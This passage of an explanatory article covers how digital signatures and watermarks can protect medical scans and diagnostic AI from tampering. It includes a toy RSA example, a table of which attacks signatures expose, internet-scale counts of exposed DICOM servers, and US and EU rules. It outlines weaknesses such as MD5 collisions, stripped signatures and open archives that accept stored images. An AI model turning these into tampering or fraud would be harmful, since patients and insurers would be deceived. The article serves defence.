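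3. The archive delivers the file to a radiologist, an AI or an insurer.
4. The recipient's software calculates a new hash from the data it received and uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature.
5. If the two hashes differ, the data changed after the scanner signed them.

DICOM's signatures use a method called RSA. The public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. With h for the hash and s for the signature:

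signing: s = hᵈ mod n

checking: h = sᵉ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n is 33, e is 3, d is 7 and the hash is 4. The scanner calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the hash. If someone alters the image and its hash becomes 9, the signature still gives 4, and the recipient can tell from the mismatch that the image was changed.

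To sign the altered image, the attacker would need d. Anyone can work out d in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor a properly chosen number of that size.

Altering or removing any of the signed data will almost certainly produce a mismatch when the signature is checked, according to LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures*, a guide for software developers. The mismatch doesn't show who changed the data or why. Compression that discards image detail would also break the signature, so a hospital that compresses its scans this way has to keep the signed originals.

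### What DICOM provides

The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a US trade body, publishes the DICOM standard, which defines two kinds of digital signature. A creator signature shows that the pixel data haven't changed since the machine made the image. An authorization signature is for the technician or doctor who approves the image. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the second signature shows that the pixel data are the same as what that person saw. A signature can also include a certified timestamp.

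The creator signature doesn't have to cover the patient's name, which leaves an opening for fraud. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) requires it to cover the pixels, details of the machine, and the unique identification numbers of the image and the examination, among other data. A manufacturer may add the name, but if the signature covers only the minimum, someone could put another patient's name on a genuine X-ray without invalidating the signature. The identification numbers would stay the same, so an insurer that kept a record of them could still notice the same X-ray in two claims.

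DICOM also leaves each site to decide how to issue and check certificates, and NEMA allows a site to issue its own. A self-issued certificate may be enough for a hospital checking its own scans. It is much less useful to an insurer reviewing a clinic's image, because the signature proves only that the clinic signed it.

The standard still permits MD5, an old hash method, but notes that MD5's inventors advise against it. Researchers have long been able to make pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest clinic might get one file signed and send the other. A recipient should therefore insist on a newer method such as SHA-256.

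An attacker can delete a scan's signature, so they may not need to forge one. An unsigned scan won't arouse suspicion in a hospital where most scans are unsigned. Signing therefore protects patients only if the recipient's software checks every signature and treats a missing one as a warning. Mirsky and colleagues advise hospitals to confirm that radiologists' viewing software does this.

### Watermarks

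A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels themselves. In a simple version, a program divides the image into blocks and uses a secret key to calculate a pattern for each block. It then writes the pattern into the last binary digit of each pixel value. If someone repaints part of a lung, the pattern no longer matches in those blocks, so the watermark also shows where the edit is.

A watermark that changes only the last binary digit of a pixel's value seems unlikely to interfere with diagnosis. It moves the pixel by at most one level, and a CT scan typically has 4,096 levels, so the change is well below the scan's ordinary noise. Still, the usual objection to watermarks is that the noise they add might interfere with diagnosis, and Mirsky and colleagues suggested this as a reason why they had found no medical device or product that used one.

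A faint watermark shouldn't change an AI's output much, because it acts like the coin-toss noise in the earlier mole example and would move that score by only about 0.0001. But a watermark that has to survive compression needs to be stronger, and its maker would have to show that it doesn't affect diagnosis. A signature avoids this problem because it doesn't change the pixels.

RSNA's press release on fake X-rays recommends both watermarks and signatures. The watermarks would carry ownership or identity data, and the signatures would be linked to the technologist who took the image. That link could discourage insiders from faking images, since a fake would be traceable to the person whose signature it carried.

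Mirsky and colleagues also considered using a sensor's own noise as a natural watermark. Each camera sensor responds slightly unevenly to light, which leaves a faint pattern in its pictures. The existing method they looked at didn't work on CT scans without changes, because computing slices from the X-ray readings alters the pattern.

### Outside intruders and dishonest clinics

Signatures work best against an outsider who breaks into a hospital's network and alters scans in the archive or on their way to it. The intruder doesn't have the scanner's private key, and the hospital wants to catch them.

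A dishonest clinic is a harder case because it controls the camera or scanner. In the melanoma scheme, a signature would help only if the manufacturer had locked the private key inside the camera, where the dermatologist couldn't use it to sign an edited file. DICOM doesn't ensure this. Service or installation engineers typically set up the key, so someone at the clinic may be able to obtain it.

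| What the attacker does | Would a signature made at capture expose it? |
|---|---|
| Alters a scan in the archive or on its way there | Yes, if the recipient's software checks |
| Perturbs a photograph before sending it to an insurer | Yes, if the clinic can't use the camera's key |
| Puts a different name on a genuine scan | Only if the signature covers the name |
| Fixes a patch to the lens or picks a convenient angle | No, because the file is a true record of what the camera saw |
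| Photographs an edited picture on a screen | No, for the same reason |
| Alters the image inside the scanner before it signs | No, because the scanner signs the altered version |
| Uses the signing device to sign a fake | No, because the signature is valid |

The FDA makes the same distinction in its guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), warning that cryptographic schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". The guidance adds that the protection these schemes offer depends on the secrecy of the keys and the integrity of the devices that hold them. It also advises manufacturers to ensure that someone who takes over one device can't learn the keys of others. If every camera of one model shared a key, one dishonest owner could sign fake images in the name of any clinic that used that model.

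An insurer could make cheating harder by having the camera sign each photograph and immediately send its hash to an independent body. A clinic then couldn't replace the photograph weeks later without detection. The clinic could still stage the photograph or choose among several, but the independent record would show how many it had taken.

### How exposed are hospital archives?

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find 1,849 DICOM servers that anyone could reach from the internet. With one hospital's permission, they also intercepted and manipulated CT scans on its network. The hospital's archive software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its customers didn't encrypt traffic within their imaging networks because "it is not common practice". Some suppliers offered digital signatures, but the researchers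 had never seen them in use.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2019), in *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*, responded that he didn't think the device industry had considered data integrity and authentication "at all". That was a little unfair, since DICOM already provided for signatures, but they weren't being used.

Recent scans of the internet have found more exposed systems:

| Source | What it counted | Number |
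|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues, 2019 | DICOM servers found with Shodan | 1,849 |
| Trend Micro | DICOM servers found with Shodan | 3,627 |
| Brüggemann and colleagues, October 2025 | DICOM services that answered | 9,141 |
| Brüggemann and colleagues, October 2025 | Services that gave access to patient records without a login | 1,780 |
| Yaben and colleagues, January 2026 | Systems that accepted connections without a login, after removing suspected decoys | 3,979 |

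The first two rows both come from the search engine Shodan and suggest that exposure has roughly doubled, although Shodan's coverage may also have improved. HIPAA Journal reports that the 3,627 servers were in more than 100 countries, with 1,189 in the United States. Trend Micro, which sells products to protect such servers, reports in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* that 99.56% of the servers accepted connections without checking the name that DICOM software uses to identify itself.

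The larger count, from *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), includes decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Of the 26 people who answered the team's questionnaire for operators of exposed systems, 13 volunteered that theirs was a decoy. Only about half of the 9,141 services completed a DICOM connection, and fewer than 5% supported encryption.

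In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) tried to remove decoys by discarding 2,625 of 6,646 apparent systems, including some where a single address offered DICOM in implausibly many ways. All 3,979 vulnerable systems that remained lacked encryption.

Yaben and colleagues couldn't identify the owners of most of these systems. They linked only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, so the figures don't show that thousands of hospitals have left their archives open. They doubt that the rest hold only test data, because an earlier survey found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 exposed servers. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) counted more than 30 exposed systems in the UK but didn't test whether they gave access to patient records.

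Attackers may be able to tamper with scans in an open archive as well as steal them. Yaben and colleagues installed six DICOM products in their laboratory and found that none required a login for DICOM connections by default. Anyone who connected could use every DICOM operation, including storing new images. The researchers didn't try this on other people's systems, so they don't know how many of the 3,979 would accept a false scan.

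Decoys give some idea of what visitors look for. Over 324 days, Yaben and colleagues' two decoys received 15 requests for patient records in bulk, 12 of them from one academic institution. Neither team reports an attempt to alter an image, but this is weak evidence that nobody wants to, because the decoys gave simple, artificial responses and serious intruders may have recognized them as decoys.

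Four weeks after Brüggemann and colleagues warned the operators, the number of exposed DICOM hosts had fallen by only 1.6%. Yaben and colleagues report that most suppliers reacted with resistance or scepticism, and some blamed their customers.

Brüggemann and colleagues offer a reasonable excuse for leaving encryption off inside a hospital. An expired certificate can stop two machines from communicating while a patient is waiting. A signature check could cause similar trouble if the viewing software refused to open a scan whose certificate had expired. Opening the scan with a warning would be safer, but the hospital would have to keep its certificates up to date, or staff would learn to ignore the warnings.

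### What regulators require

Privacy law already covers part of the problem. Yaben and colleagues argue that systems as open as those they found breach both HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the EU's data protection regulation, because they lack encryption and access controls. HIPAA's security rule also includes a provision for checking that nobody has improperly altered patient data, but it doesn't require digital signatures.

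In the US, Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act puts separate duties on manufacturers of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer applying to market such a device must give the FDA a plan for handling newly discovered weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide updates. The section doesn't mention adversarial images or image signatures. Its duties apply when a manufacturer submits a device for review, so it doesn't require a hospital to replace an old scanner that can't sign its images.

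The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reissued in February 2026, recommends that devices verify the integrity of all incoming data and provide a way to check that the data they send out are authentic. A scanner and a diagnostic AI that followed this advice fully would probably use digital signatures or something equivalent. But the guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may meet the law in another way.

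The guidance also recommends checking that incoming data are in the right format and within safe ranges. A perturbed image would pass both checks, since it is an ordinary image file with ordinary pixel values.

The FDA's guidance on AI is less settled. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) proposes what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled devices and how they should manage risk over a device's life. The agency published it in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for implementation", and it was still a draft in July 2026. The agency has finalized *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), but that guidance covers planned changes to AI software after it reaches the market.

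The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal duty to defend diagnostic AI against adversarial images. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic AI, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must guard against "where appropriate". It doesn't specify a perturbation limit, test or pass mark, so a manufacturer could satisfy it in many ways. The article refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear whether it covers attacks by a clinic that is authorized to submit images.

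This duty doesn't yet apply to the makers of diagnostic AI. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as August 2028.

None of these US or EU rules explicitly requires a manufacturer to test a diagnostic AI against adversarial images, or a scanner to sign its images. A regulator could still ask for such a test when reviewing a particular product. The rules also leave out much of the insurance problem, because the FDA's guidance covers medical devices, and software that only checks claims is probably not one.

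Insurers can set their own evidence requirements for payment without waiting for a regulator. China's state insurer already does this through its pricing rule on uploaded scans. An insurer elsewhere could ask for signed originals, starting with expensive procedures, where a false image would bring in the most money. To stop a dishonest clinic from signing altered scans, the insurer would have to accept only signatures from keys that the clinic doesn't control.
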